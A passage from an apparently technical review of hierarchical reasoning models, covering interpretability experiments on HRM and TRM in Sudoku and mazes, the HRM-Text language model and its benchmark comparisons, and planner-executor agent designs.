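For a state with only two numbers that vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 2²/2 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 10²/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variation is in one direction. If the second number never changes, the ratio is 1.

Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio for an HRM trained on their full Sudoku set, using its states while it solved 100 puzzles. They did the same for an untrained copy with random parameters.

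| Network | High-level state | Low-level state | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 89.95 | 30.22 | 2.98 |
| Untrained | 40.75 | 42.09 | 0.97 |

In mice, the participation ratio of neural activity tends to rise from sensory areas to areas that combine many kinds of information. Wang and colleagues give about 2.25 as the mouse equivalent of HRM's 2.98. They suggest that HRM has learned a principle that brains also use for flexible reasoning, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The participation ratio measures how varied activity is, not how slowly it changes, so it doesn't link HRM's two speeds to the timescales of the cortex.

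The untrained copy shows that the difference between the modules comes from training, but not that the high-level module learned to plan. z_H may simply hold the current answer, as Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed. Each puzzle has a different solution, so a state that stores solutions has to vary in more directions as the number of puzzles grows. Wang and colleagues found that the ratio for z_H did rise when they went from 10 puzzles to 100, while the ratio for z_L stayed about the same. If z_H ended up at a separate point for each puzzle, with all the points equally far apart, 100 puzzles would give a ratio of 99.

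This explanation is also untested, and it doesn't account for the low ratio of z_L, which also receives a different puzzle each time. One test would be to measure the ratio in a trained flat loop, whose only state must hold the answer. If that ratio also rose with the number of puzzles, the high value for z_H would be little evidence of planning.

HRM's similarity to mice also depends on how many puzzles the calculation includes. The ratio for z_H grows with the number of puzzles and the ratio for z_L doesn't, so HRM's figure would be lower than 2.98 with 10 puzzles and might be higher with 1,000.

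### Failures on almost finished puzzles

Ren and Liu studied how HRM's state changes from one segment to the next. They treated each segment as a single step and ignored the two modules inside it, so their results concern the outer loop more than the hierarchy.

On very easy Sudokus, with only one row or one cell left to fill, a trained HRM often found the solution within a few segments and then changed it to a wrong answer. It kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. Less often, it failed in every segment on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which a person could fill by checking which digit was missing from the row.

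Adding easier copies of the training puzzles eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. The architecture can therefore learn to keep a finished answer, but it doesn't reliably learn this from very hard puzzles alone.

### Sudden solutions and false resting points

Ren and Liu found that HRM's error on an individual Sudoku drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls abruptly to zero or never reaches it. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment because the abrupt drop comes at different times for different puzzles.

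They describe four kinds of run: HRM solves the puzzle within a few segments, stays near a wrong answer for a while before jumping to the right one, wanders without settling, or settles on a wrong answer. In one example, they started HRM from many different states and found two competing resting points, one correct and one false. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started nearer the correct point, but stayed at the false one for many segments or permanently when it started nearer to that.

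Ren and Liu suggest that a false resting point is hard to leave because nearby answers break more rules. For example, correcting a grid with two 6s in one column might require changing five cells together, and changing only one of them would create new conflicts. When they counted the conflicts in answers between the false point and the true one, the number rose slightly before falling to zero. They consider it premature to conclude that HRM works by minimising conflicts. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model's design by making its resting points the points where an energy function's gradient is zero.

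False resting points probably explain only some of the failures. Rodrigues and Kang tracked HRM's state on 200 Sudokus. On the 93 it solved, the updates to the state shrank to about 3% of their original size, but on the 107 it failed, the state usually kept changing.

### Combining many attempts

If HRM gets stuck because of where it starts, a different starting point might help. Adding noise directly to the state didn't work consistently, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the model. They relabelled the digits, for example by swapping 4s and 7s, and reversed the relabelling in the answer. They also used ten saved versions of the model from the second half of training. They counted runs that didn't halt within the limit as failures and chose the final answer by a vote among the other runs' answers.

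| Method | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| HRM, one run | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Saved versions and relabelled puzzles | 85.4% |
| Easier training copies, one run | 59.9% |
| All three methods | 96.9% |

Using nine relabelled copies of each puzzle added 18 points, although HRM had trained on puzzles altered in similar ways. It had evidently not learned to treat the copies as equivalent. The 96.9% comes from many runs per puzzle, so it isn't directly comparable with single-run scores.

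The time a run takes to halt also helps identify correct answers. Glass and colleagues describe work by Dillon that reached 97% by running a group of models and accepting the answer from whichever halted first.

### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour looks more like guessing than reasoning. Most segments seem to make no progress, the model can finish in a step or two from a good starting point, and extra attempts help a lot. They argue that someone who reasons carefully gains less from repeated attempts.

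But random guessing would almost never solve a Sudoku. Even with only two candidates for each of 50 empty cells, there are about a million billion possible grids. HRM must have learned something that guides it to plausible answers.

A model that reaches a solution suddenly may also be searching systematically, because a person who guesses and backtracks may have a wrong grid until shortly before the end. Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's intermediate states and thought its Sudoku answers resembled this kind of search. On mazes, the model seemed to explore several routes at once and then drop the bad ones. The researchers didn't claim to know what algorithm HRM uses, and a sequence of changing grids isn't enough to identify it.

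Running a model for longer can also solve puzzles it seemed to have failed. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudokus for up to 512 segments instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for a version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for one without. The attention version solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had not solved after 16 segments. Of the 875 puzzles it solved in total, it kept the solution on 859, and it lost the solution on the other 16 but recovered it by the end.

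These late solutions don't rule out guessing. Half of them came within 46 extra segments. If every extra segment had the same chance of finding the solution, a quarter would have come within 19 and three quarters within 92. The actual figures were 17 and 114, which is fairly close. But with a constant chance, almost no puzzles would have remained unsolved after 512 segments, and 125 did. Some puzzles must have been much harder for the model than others, although Krishna and colleagues found that standard difficulty ratings did not explain which ones.

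"Guided trial and error" is probably a better description than "guessing", because the model's repeated attempts depend on what it has learned. Nobody has shown, however, that it keeps track of which possibilities it has ruled out.

### Erasing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang, in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined the two modules separately. They first compared HRM with models that have only one state. Their best recurrent transformer solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus, slightly more than HRM, and a Universal Transformer solved 48.4%. A plain transformer solved almost none. They chose the 51.4% checkpoint from four by its score on the test puzzles, and the other three scored between 25% and 34%. The result shows that a single-state recurrent model can match HRM, but not that it does so reliably.

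They then altered HRM's states during a run. They either erased a state, by setting all its numbers to zero, or swapped it for the state from a different puzzle at the same point in the run. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each change, measured by correct cells for Sudoku and by valid routes for mazes.

| Change | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Maze, z_H | Maze, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
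| Erase in every segment | 19.3 | 19.3 | 32.5 | 8.5 |
| Erase in the last segment only | 26.0 | 1.0 or less | 38.5 | 4.5 or less |
| Swap in the fifth segment | 60.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.2 |
| Swap in the last segment | 66.7 | 0.1 | 26 | 43 to 56 |

On Sudoku, the solution is mainly in z_H. Swapping in another puzzle's z_H in the last segment reduced the share of correct cells from 78.3% to 11.6%, while swapping z_L had little effect. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about 11% of cells, so after the z_H swap the model was apparently producing the other puzzle's answer.

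Other experiments support this conclusion. Freezing z_H near the start of a run lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it from the fifth segment lowered accuracy by only 2.0, because by then z_H already contained most of the answer. Freezing z_L had almost no effect. Replacing a puzzle's z_H with its own z_H from a later segment raised accuracy by up to 0.8 points, and replacing it with one from an earlier segment lowered accuracy by up to 0.6. In TRM, Krishna and colleagues found that z_H changed abruptly when the model solved a puzzle. For 99.3% of the puzzles the model solved late, this was the largest change in z_H up to that point. The change in z_L was its largest up to that point for only 35% of them.

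HRM still needs z_L on Sudoku. Erasing either state in every segment left about 62% of cells correct, roughly the same as the plain transformer without a loop. Erasing z_L once does little harm because the model can rebuild it from z_H and the puzzle, but erasing it in every segment prevents that work from accumulating.

On mazes, z_L holds the route for most of the run. Replacing z_L with the state from another maze ruined about half of the routes, while replacing z_H had almost no effect until the last segment, when the model needs z_H to produce the answer. Erasing z_L did much less damage than replacing it, perhaps because the model can recompute the route from a blank state, whereas a wrong route misleads it.

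The maze results provide less evidence about a prolonged division of labour, because HRM found most of its valid routes within two segments. It produced a valid route for 24.7% of mazes after the first segment and 88.7% after the second, then levelled off at about 93%.

The names "planner" and "executor" don't describe fixed roles. On Sudoku, the high-level state holds a detailed answer, and on mazes, the low-level state holds the overall route, which is the closest thing to a plan in either puzzle.

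A related model depends more heavily on both states. Shen and colleagues' single-network model normally solved 55.1% of Sudokus and 71.0% of mazes in their test, but freezing either state reduced both scores to zero. These results don't contradict those for HRM, because the model was different and the test counted only fully correct puzzles, a much stricter measure than the share of correct cells. However, a state that seems unimportant in one trained model may be essential in another.

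### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Researchers often study a network by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from the network's state. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes to predict whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, whether it was correct, and whether a maze answer contained a valid route. Accuracy was often close to 90% and was similar for z_H and z_L.

Some of these accuracies are only slightly higher than always guessing the more common answer would give. HRM gets roughly 80% of Sudoku cells right, so always answering "correct" would do nearly as well as the probe's 82.5%. HRM's route is valid in about 92% of mazes, so always answering "valid" would score about 92%. The probe on z_L scored 92.1%, and the probe on z_H scored 95.7%.

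To test whether HRM uses this information, Rodrigues and Kang removed the direction in the state that each probe relied on. This had little effect, no more than removing a random direction. A probe can read information from a direction even if the model doesn't use that direction. HRM may still use information about rule violations, however, since the same information could also be present in other directions.

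They next tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. The two removals also had similar effects on mazes and ARC-AGI-2. When they retrained HRM with an error signal that covered the whole segment, both removals lowered the Sudoku score much more, but by almost the same amount (29.64 and 29.63 points).

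Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state instead of concentrating it in a few important features. The autoencoder may also explain part of the result, because converting a state into features and back distorts it somewhat, whichever features they remove. That distortion could cause much of the loss in both cases. They also ranked features by how active they were, which may not identify the ones that matter most.

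### How far each level's influence reaches

One might expect a planner to affect the whole puzzle and an executor to handle local details. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) tested this by adding noise to the state at one position and measuring what share of the resulting change stayed nearby. Nearby meant on neighbouring squares of a maze route, in the same 3 by 3 box in a Sudoku, or in the same coloured object in ARC-AGI.

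The high-level state was at least as local as the low-level one in both HRM and TRM, on all three kinds of puzzle. In HRM on Sudoku, the local shares were almost equal, at 0.374 for the high level and 0.371 for the low level, compared with 0.111 expected by chance. In TRM on mazes, the local share was 0.580 for the high level and 0.032 for the low level, with 0.026 expected by chance. But the influence of the high-level state can spread over time. When Miyanishi and Morimura measured it from one cycle to another in TRM on mazes, the local share was 0.039.

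A second measure, based on the Jacobian, reversed the result for HRM. The Jacobian describes the effect of extremely small changes, and this measure counted only the influence that stayed at the same position. The low level was more local than the high level, by 0.331 to 0.225 on mazes and 0.289 to 0.205 on Sudoku. Miyanishi and Morimura give more weight to the noise experiment because larger changes are closer to what happens in a working model. However, the noise experiment used only 30 to 50 examples for each model and puzzle, and they studied only one trained model in each case.

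Shen and colleagues found evidence for the usual picture of a high-level planner and a low-level executor. In their model, low-level updates attended more to nearby cells than high-level updates did, on both Sudoku and mazes. They then tested whether this difference mattered by altering the attention. Spreading low-level attention evenly over the whole Sudoku reduced the share of puzzles solved from 55.2% to zero, while doing the same to high-level attention reduced it only to 36.9%. On mazes, restricting high-level attention to nearby squares lowered the share solved from 71.0% to 55.4%, although almost as many individual squares were correct as before. The high-level updates therefore seem to help join local pieces into a complete route.

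Even so, high-level updates also depend on local information. When Shen and colleagues stopped them from using cells in the same row, column or box, the model solved only 0.8% of Sudokus. Their results can be compatible with the noise experiment, because a cell can gather information from the whole grid while a change to that cell mostly affects its neighbours. Miyanishi and Morimura point out that calling a state high-level doesn't establish how far its influence reaches.

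### Inspecting reasoning that leaves no text

HRM's designers consider it an advantage that the model doesn't have to write out its reasoning, but Rodrigues and Kang note that this also removes the most accessible record of how it reached an answer. The output network can turn z_H into a proposed solution after every segment. Comparing these solutions can show, for example, that a cell changed from a 4 to a 7, but not why it changed.

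Their probe results show that a probe can read information that the model barely uses. An inspector who finds a signal for broken rules might assume that the model uses it to correct mistakes, but removing that signal changes almost nothing. They recommend testing such findings by intervening on the model, and they think recurrent models need better tools than probes and current sparse autoencoders.

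Interventions are also harder to interpret in a model that loops. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes experiments that replaced one concept with another inside a language model while it was working out an answer. When the edit applied only to the second loop, later loops recomputed the original concept from the text and partly restored the original answer. To prevent this, the edit had to continue through every remaining loop. An edit that has little effect may therefore have changed something important that the model later recomputed.

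Rodrigues and Kang see some value in HRM's hierarchy for studying the model, even though it doesn't clearly improve accuracy. The two separate states give researchers two places to intervene, and the effects differ enough to be informative. But researchers still have to establish what each state does on each task, because z_H doesn't always hold the plan. In mazes, for example, it doesn't hold the route.

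Miyanishi and Morimura are concerned about robots and vehicles, where it matters whether a movement depends on the intended route. Decoding a plausible plan from the model's state wouldn't show that it does. They suggest training models with separate objectives for local moves and overall routes, then checking whether information travels the expected distance, but they haven't tried this. They also warn that overconfidence in such measurements could lead people to trust an unsafe system, and they recommend using the measurements alongside ordinary safety tests.

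## Language models with slow and fast modules

Language tests HRM's design differently, because a language model has to answer many kinds of question and store a great deal of knowledge. In May 2026, HRM's designers published *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a one-billion-parameter language model based on HRM. They trained it from scratch in 46 hours for about $1,500 and compared its scores with those of open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters.

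### From puzzles to text

A language model produces its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. HRM-Text's two modules have 16 layers each, compared with four in HRM. HRM-Text uses the same schedule as LoopVL, with two cycles of three low-level updates and one high-level update each. This makes eight module calls before it predicts a token.

The code in Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the company's page for the model on Hugging Face, shows that the update rules are simpler than HRM's:

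z_L ← f_L( z_L + z_H )

z_H ← f_H( z_H + z_L )

HRM adds the puzzle to every low-level update, whereas in HRM-Text the text enters only once, as the starting value of z_H. Because z_H stays fixed for the first three updates, the original text remains available to the low-level module during those updates.

Both modules process every token each time they run. The high-level module is slow only in that it runs less often, unlike the upper layers of Chung and colleagues' network, which updated once per word or phrase.

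HRM-Text has no outer refinement loop, although that loop made the largest difference to HRM's puzzle scores in ARC Prize's experiments. Wang and colleagues also left out learned halting, to keep the design simple.

### Keeping the loop stable

Repeating the same layers can make the numbers in the state grow with each pass. Transformers control this with normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. PostNorm rescales the state after each layer adds its output. This keeps the state within bounds but can weaken the error signal in a deep network. PreNorm rescales only the copy of the state that each layer takes as input. This gives the error signal a clear path back, but the state can keep growing.

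HRM-Text uses PreNorm inside each module and adds a final normalisation at the module's exit, a combination that Wang and colleagues call MagicNorm. In the forward pass, the state goes through this final normalisation eight times, which keeps it from growing without limit. The error signal passes back through the final normalisation at most five times, so the signal weakens less.

Early in training, the error signal passes back through only the last two module calls, as in HRM. The number of calls then gradually increases to the last five, which include both high-level updates. When Wang and colleagues backpropagated through all eight calls, the gradients were usually of similar size but occasionally became far larger. Five calls was the most they could use while keeping training stable.

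### HRM-Text against other designs at equal compute

Wang and colleagues compared HRM-Text with five other models trained with about the same compute. They estimate compute by counting two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which gives six for an ordinary transformer. HRM-Text makes eight calls to modules that each hold half of its main layers, which is equivalent to running the whole network four times. The backward pass covers five of these calls, equivalent to two and a half runs. HRM-Text therefore uses 2 × 4 + 4 × 2.5 = 18 operations per parameter for each token, so an ordinary transformer of the same size can train on about three times as many tokens with the same compute.

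Two of the competing models use flat recurrence. The looped transformer repeats its whole stack of layers, while RINS (recursive inference scaling) repeats the first part of the network seven times and then runs the rest once. The table shows scores on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. Answering them often requires counting or arithmetic.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | DROP |
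|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 82.21 |
| RINS | 1 billion | 60 billion | 79.92 |
| Transformer, deeper | 3 billion | 60 billion | 76.95 |
| Looped transformer | 1 billion | 60 billion | 76.20 |
| Transformer | 1 billion | 170 billion | 75.30 |
| Transformer, wider | 3 billion | 60 billion | 74.04 |

On this test, looping alone added less than a point to the small transformer's score, while HRM-Text scored six points more than the looped transformer. RINS is more similar to HRM-Text. If it splits its network into equal halves, which is consistent with its compute in the paper, it also makes eight module calls, but it uses the second module only at the end. In that case, the 2.3-point gap between RINS and HRM-Text is the study's closest measure of the effect of the hierarchy alone.

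HRM-Text also scored highest on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 60.73%. A three-billion-parameter transformer came second with 56.67%, and the one-billion-parameter transformer scored 53.15%. The gap was smaller on ARC-C, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, where HRM-Text scored 81.91% and one of the larger transformers scored 80.46%.

These results come from one training run per model, and Wang and colleagues don't describe tuning each rival model separately. A gap of two points could be due to chance or to settings that suited HRM-Text. HRM-Text's own scores vary by about that much within the paper. The main results list 60.73% on MMLU and 86.18% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while an appendix on inference lists 61.89% and 88.17%. Computation was also matched only for training. In use, HRM-Text does about four times as much calculation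 per token as a transformer of its size, and probably more than a transformer with three billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues suggest that HRM-Text does better because it makes more use of its later layers. They applied the output layer to states from partway through the calculation and compared the predictions with the final one. In the ordinary and looped transformers the predictions settled early, while in HRM-Text they kept changing until late. This fits the idea that each high-level update gives the low-level module new computation to do. But, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the output layer may decode the low-level states incorrectly, which would also make the late predictions look unsettled.

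### One network or two

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of TRM, which uses one network for both roles. Each TRM call runs all of its main layers, whereas each HRM-Text call runs half of its own, so with the same compute TRM must make fewer calls or have fewer parameters.

The one-billion-parameter TRM made only one low-level update per cycle. Its training was unstable, and it scored 67.63% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with HRM-Text's 84.53%. Wang and colleagues think the shorter schedule probably caused the instability, so the result doesn't show that sharing a network fails at this size.

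A TRM with 0.6 billion parameters trained stably with the full schedule and scored 78.47% on GSM8K and 79.91% on DROP. An HRM-Text of the same size scored 78.39% and 78.07% with half the compute. The one-billion-parameter HRM-Text used about as much compute as this TRM and scored higher on both benchmarks.

Separate networks seem to help on language, although they gave no consistent benefit on puzzles. The simplest explanation is that they let a model have more parameters for the same compute. Extra parameters make overfitting more likely when a model trains on 1,000 puzzles, but they give it room to store knowledge when it trains on 40 billion different tokens. This is a reason to have two modules, but it doesn't require one of them to be slow.

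### How much the training recipe contributes

A language model normally learns by predicting every token in its training text. HRM-Text instead trains on pairs of instructions and responses, and computes the loss only on the response. It also changes the attention mask, which determines which other tokens each token can use information from. Under the usual causal mask, each token can use only earlier ones. HRM-Text's PrefixLM mask lets all the tokens in the instruction use one another, while tokens in the response can still use only earlier ones.

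Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time to an ordinary transformer and to HRM-Text, with equal compute throughout.

| Model | Loss covers | Mask | MMLU | DROP | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Everything | Causal | 40.55 | 38.24 | 39.94 | 48.37 |
| Transformer | Response | Causal | 47.72 | 54.24 | 76.57 | 69.75 |
| Transformer | Response | PrefixLM | 53.15 | 75.30 | 83.58 | 75.06 |
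| HRM-Text | Everything | Causal | 43.68 | 42.74 | 55.98 | 66.19 |
| HRM-Text | Response | Causal | 50.60 | 62.39 | 67.28 | 79.91 |
| HRM-Text | Response | PrefixLM | 60.73 | 82.21 | 86.18 | 84.53 |

On MMLU, the new objective and mask raised the ordinary transformer's score by 12.6 points, and changing the architecture added 7.6. On DROP, the objective and mask added 37 points and the architecture added 7. Some of the gain from the objective and mask may come from answers in the right form rather than better reasoning, since the transformer without them scored 39.94% on BoolQ, where guessing would get about half the questions right.

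How much the architecture helps also depends on the mask. With the causal mask that most language models use, HRM-Text's lead on MMLU was only about three points, and on BoolQ, with the loss on the response alone, it scored nine points lower than the transformer. A possible reason is that the PrefixLM mask lets the model revise every position in an instruction in light of every other, as it can in a Sudoku grid. Under a causal mask, the first words of a question can't use the later ones, however many times the model loops.

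### The claim of up to 432 times less compute

Wang and colleagues estimate that HRM-Text used 96 times less training compute than Google's Gemma 3 4B and 432 times less than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 2B, with the other open models they compared in between. HRM-Text scored higher than all of them on DROP, GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. It did less well on tests that depend more on broad knowledge. On MMLU it scored 60.7%, while Ouro 1.4B, a looped language model, scored 67.4%.

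The paper also reports that HRM-Text used 100 to 900 times fewer training tokens than other models. This range counts the 40 billion unique tokens in its data, but the model processed 60 billion because some were repeated. Using 60 billion lowers the largest ratio to 600. The range also leaves out Huginn, another looped model in the comparison, which trained on only about 13 times as many tokens as HRM-Text.

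Most of the compute saving doesn't depend on the hierarchy. The ordinary one-billion-parameter transformer in the matched comparison used the same compute as HRM-Text, and so 96 to 432 times less than the open models. It scored 75.30% on DROP, higher than any of the open models, and 75.06% on GSM8K, nearly equal to the 75.5% of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

HRM-Text used all of its training compute on instructions and responses, many of them similar in form to the tests, while the open models used most of theirs on raw text, which prepares them for a wider range of uses. Of the 176.5 billion tokens in HRM-Text's source collection, 138.7 billion are general instructions, largely from FLAN and Tasksource, which turn existing language datasets into questions and answers. Wang and colleagues limited how much they drew from each source and added rewritten Wikipedia material, maths problems,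 textbook exercises and up to a million Sudokus. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting data as dominated by multiple-choice tasks, which is also the format of MMLU and ARC-C.

Some of the data also contains answers from reasoning models. Wang and colleagues removed the models' long chains of thought and kept the final responses. The compute estimate covers HRM-Text's own training but not the compute used to produce this material.

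Wang and colleagues tested for contamination, meaning test questions that also appear in the training data. They looked for matching runs of 13 and 20 tokens, then checked whether the model did better on questions with more overlap. By their criterion, the effect was significant only on DROP, and only with 13-token runs. About 31% of DROP's questions had at least 80% of their tokens in matching runs. The model scored 85.5% on those questions and 81.1% on those with little or no overlap, so contamination explains little of its DROP score. However, a search for exact matches can miss reworded questions.

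The scores for the rival models are less certain. Wang and colleagues took them from the original papers where they could and otherwise ran the models themselves. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues later tested several of the same models and got quite different results.

| Model | GSM8K, HRM-Text paper | GSM8K, Mimir paper | MATH, HRM-Text paper | MATH, Mimir paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 84.5 | 84.8 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
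| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.0 | 73.7 | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 78.9 | 63.5 | 22.4 | 51.6 |

HRM-Text's own scores held up, but its 22-point lead over Qwen3.5 2B on MATH almost disappeared. In the same tests, it scored zero on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while Qwen3.5 2B scored 47.6%. Sapient Intelligence attributes this weakness to a lack of code in the training data and describes the model as a starting point for further training rather than a finished assistant.

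### A flat loop that failed to learn

Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, directly compared hierarchical and flat recurrence. The hierarchical model, HRM-LM, has 1.23 billion parameters and two modules, each a single wide transformer layer. The low-level module updates 12 times and the high-level module four times. The flat model is a Universal Transformer with 1.22 billion parameters that applies one even wider layer 12 times. Both models learned to predict ordinary web text.

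After 10,000 training steps, the hierarchical model had a loss of 4.18, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 65. The flat model had a loss of about 7.6, which corresponds to about 1 in 2,000. Han attributes the gap to the two-speed hierarchy, since the flat model stayed near 7.6 in several runs with different settings.

But the flat model's results look more like failed training than a limit of flat recurrence. Its loss was 6.40 with 474 million parameters and rose to about 7.6 with 820 million, although a larger model of the same design should normally do at least as well. In a longer run of the smallest version, the gradient spiked early and the loss then stalled for thousands of steps. Flat looped models can learn language, as Ouro and the looped transformer in the HRM-Text study show.

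HRM-LM also differs from a Universal Transformer in ways other than its two speeds. One addition Han lists is a gate on each update, which limits the size of the state and might have prevented the flat model's failure.

Han's own ablation gives the strongest reason to doubt that the two speeds matter. The loss was 4.08 when the high-level module updated after every low-level update, and 4.20 when it updated after every three, even though the second version had three times as many low-level updates. The equal-speed version had an advantage because its error signal covered half of the low-level steps instead of a sixth, but the result still doesn't support updating the high-level module less often.

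Whether HRM-LM outperformed an ordinary four-layer transformer with 1.28 billion parameters depended on tuning. Over three random starts, the transformer's average loss was lower, at 4.70 against HRM-LM's 4.90. Han calls this a comparison with equal settings, but the transformer's learning rate was more than twice HRM-LM's. When Han tried eight combinations of settings for each model, using one random start, HRM-LM's best loss was 4.31 and the transformer's was 4.54. HRM-LM took about 4.5 times as long to process a text, so the two models did not have equal compute.

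All of these runs were short. Based on the settings Han lists, 10,000 steps covered less than a billion tokens, compared with HRM-Text's 60 billion. Differences that early in training may not last.

### Other models built on the design

Mimir, which Schneider-Kamp and colleagues released in August 2026, applies HRM-Text's design to English and Danish. It has 1.78 billion parameters and the same update schedule as HRM-Text. Its first version trained on 161 datasets, with 70.5 billion tokens per pass. Judging by the number and size of its training steps, it trained on about 430 billion tokens in total, seven times as many as HRM-Text did.

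An improved version, Mimir v1.5, averaged 77.8% on seven English tests, while HRM-Text averaged 66.1%. It also beat two flat looped models, Ouro 1.4B (60.7%) and Ouro 2.6B (70.2%), but the Ouro models were trained on different data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Mimir does show that other researchers can train the design successfully on more data. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also sent the error signal through all eight module calls in v1.5, which Wang and colleagues had found unstable. They did so by dividing each module's learning rate by the number of its calls that received the signal.

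After training, researchers varied how often each module ran. Mimir's performance declined gradually when the number of low-level updates changed, but changing the number of high-level updates broke the model. LoopVL, a model for images and text built on HRM-Text's code, was more sensitive to these changes. Its score on the image benchmark MMStar fell from 63.5% to 29.4% with one low-level update per cycle instead of three, and to almost zero with one cycle instead of two. These effects don't show that the high-level module plans, because the output layer may only depend on a high-level state produced by the update schedule used in training.

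Qian and colleagues ran a more informative test by training LoopVL from scratch on different schedules. Two schedules made the same number of layer calls. One ran three low-level updates and then one high-level update, while the other ran two cycles with one update of each kind. The equal-speed version scored higher on all five tests, including MMStar (60.8% against 58.1%) and chart reading (65.1% against 60.4%). The full schedule did better still, but it made twice as many layer calls. As in Han's ablation, a long run of fast updates between slow ones was not the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

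*CosmicFish-HRM* (Lakkapragada, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 83 million parameters. The model has a high-level and a low-level module between two ordinary stacks of six layers. At each reasoning step the low-level module runs twice and then the high-level module runs twice, so neither is slower than the other. The model can take up to 16 steps and learns when to stop, with a small penalty for each step.

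It did slightly worse than two earlier CosmicFish models without these modules. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 26.2%, compared with 27.9% and 26.9% for the earlier models. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the test provides little information about any of the three models. Lakkapragada expects the design to help in larger models, but compares it only with models that don't loop, so the results don't show whether the hierarchy works better than flat recurrence.

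### Why the design might help more with language

HRM-Text's lead over the looped transformer and RINS is larger than any advantage the hierarchy showed in the puzzle ablations. If the lead is real, the lack of an outer loop may partly explain it. In the puzzle experiments, models without a hierarchy still had up to 16 segments to correct their answers. HRM-Text has one segment per token, so its performance depends more on how well it uses the calls within that segment.

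In its training, the error signal also reaches the segment's first high-level update, which HRM's one-step gradient leaves out. Training can therefore adjust that update according to how much it helps the calls that follow, and a network would need this to learn anything like a plan.

The high-level state may also help by carrying the original text past the first three low-level updates, so the model doesn't have to preserve every word in the low-level state while transforming it. This benefit would be unrelated to planning, and a flat loop could get it by adding the text again at every pass, as HRM does with its puzzles.

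Huang and colleagues got mixed results with a two-level loop, which is a reason for caution, although their levels shared the same layers and HRM-Text's do not. Separating these explanations would require training HRM-Text's two modules in several orders, including a flat one that adds the text at every call. Each order would need the same reach for the error signal and several random starts.

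## Language-model systems with separate planners and executors

Planner-executor systems, unlike HRM-Text, use plans written as ordinary text. The executors carry out the steps with tools such as a web browser or a database, and the results can go back to the planner.

The natural baseline for these systems is a single agent, one model that plans and acts in the same context (the text it can use at each step). A system with a separate planner and executors may outperform it for reasons other than the separation. The planner may be a stronger model, the system may use more tokens, or the executors may benefit from a fresh context with nothing irrelevant in it.

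### From a request to a series of actions

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify the top contributor and follow them. The executor receives this plan and the web page's code, and turns the first step into a click on the "Contributors" link. The planner then receives the new page, along with the earlier plan and actions, and writes a new plan that includes the information found about the top contributor. Because the plan carries this information forward, the executor can discard old page code before its next action.

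Suppose the planner had instead written "open the list of members and follow the first person", assuming that the list puts the most active member first. If the list is alphabetical, the executor can carry out both steps correctly and still follow the wrong person. An executor that sees only its current step can't repair the plan, because no step has failed. Replanning helps only if the planner reads the list and detects its order. A single agent could make the same assumption, but it would still have the original request in its context when it reached the list.

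### Planning once or replanning

ReWOO (Xu et al., 2023) plans once and then runs the tools for each subtask in a separate context (Wang, Wang et al., *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, 2026). Planners in such designs assign variables to the results of subtasks (survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, 2026). For example, a plan might be to look up a city's population and call it A, look up its area and call it B, then divide A by B. A worker can do all this without going back to the planner, which saves model calls. But the plan has no step for what to do if the search for the area finds nothing.

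Some systems still plan only once. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), the planner produces one plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first web page, and the executor then has up to 30 actions to complete the task with it.

Plan-and-Act replans after every executor step. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web-navigation tasks, an untrained model scored 9.85% alone and 14.21% with a separate planner and executor. The trained system scored 57.58% according to the paper's abstract, or 53.94% according to its introduction. Training therefore raised the score much more than separating the planner from the executor did. The gain of about four points from the separation may also come partly from the extra model calls that a planner requires.

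To train the planner, Erdogan and colleagues gave a teacher model records of successful runs and had it infer the plan behind each one, linking every step to specific actions. Plans written without access to the websites often didn't match how the sites worked. They also trained the executor, so the improvement can't be credited to a stronger planner alone.

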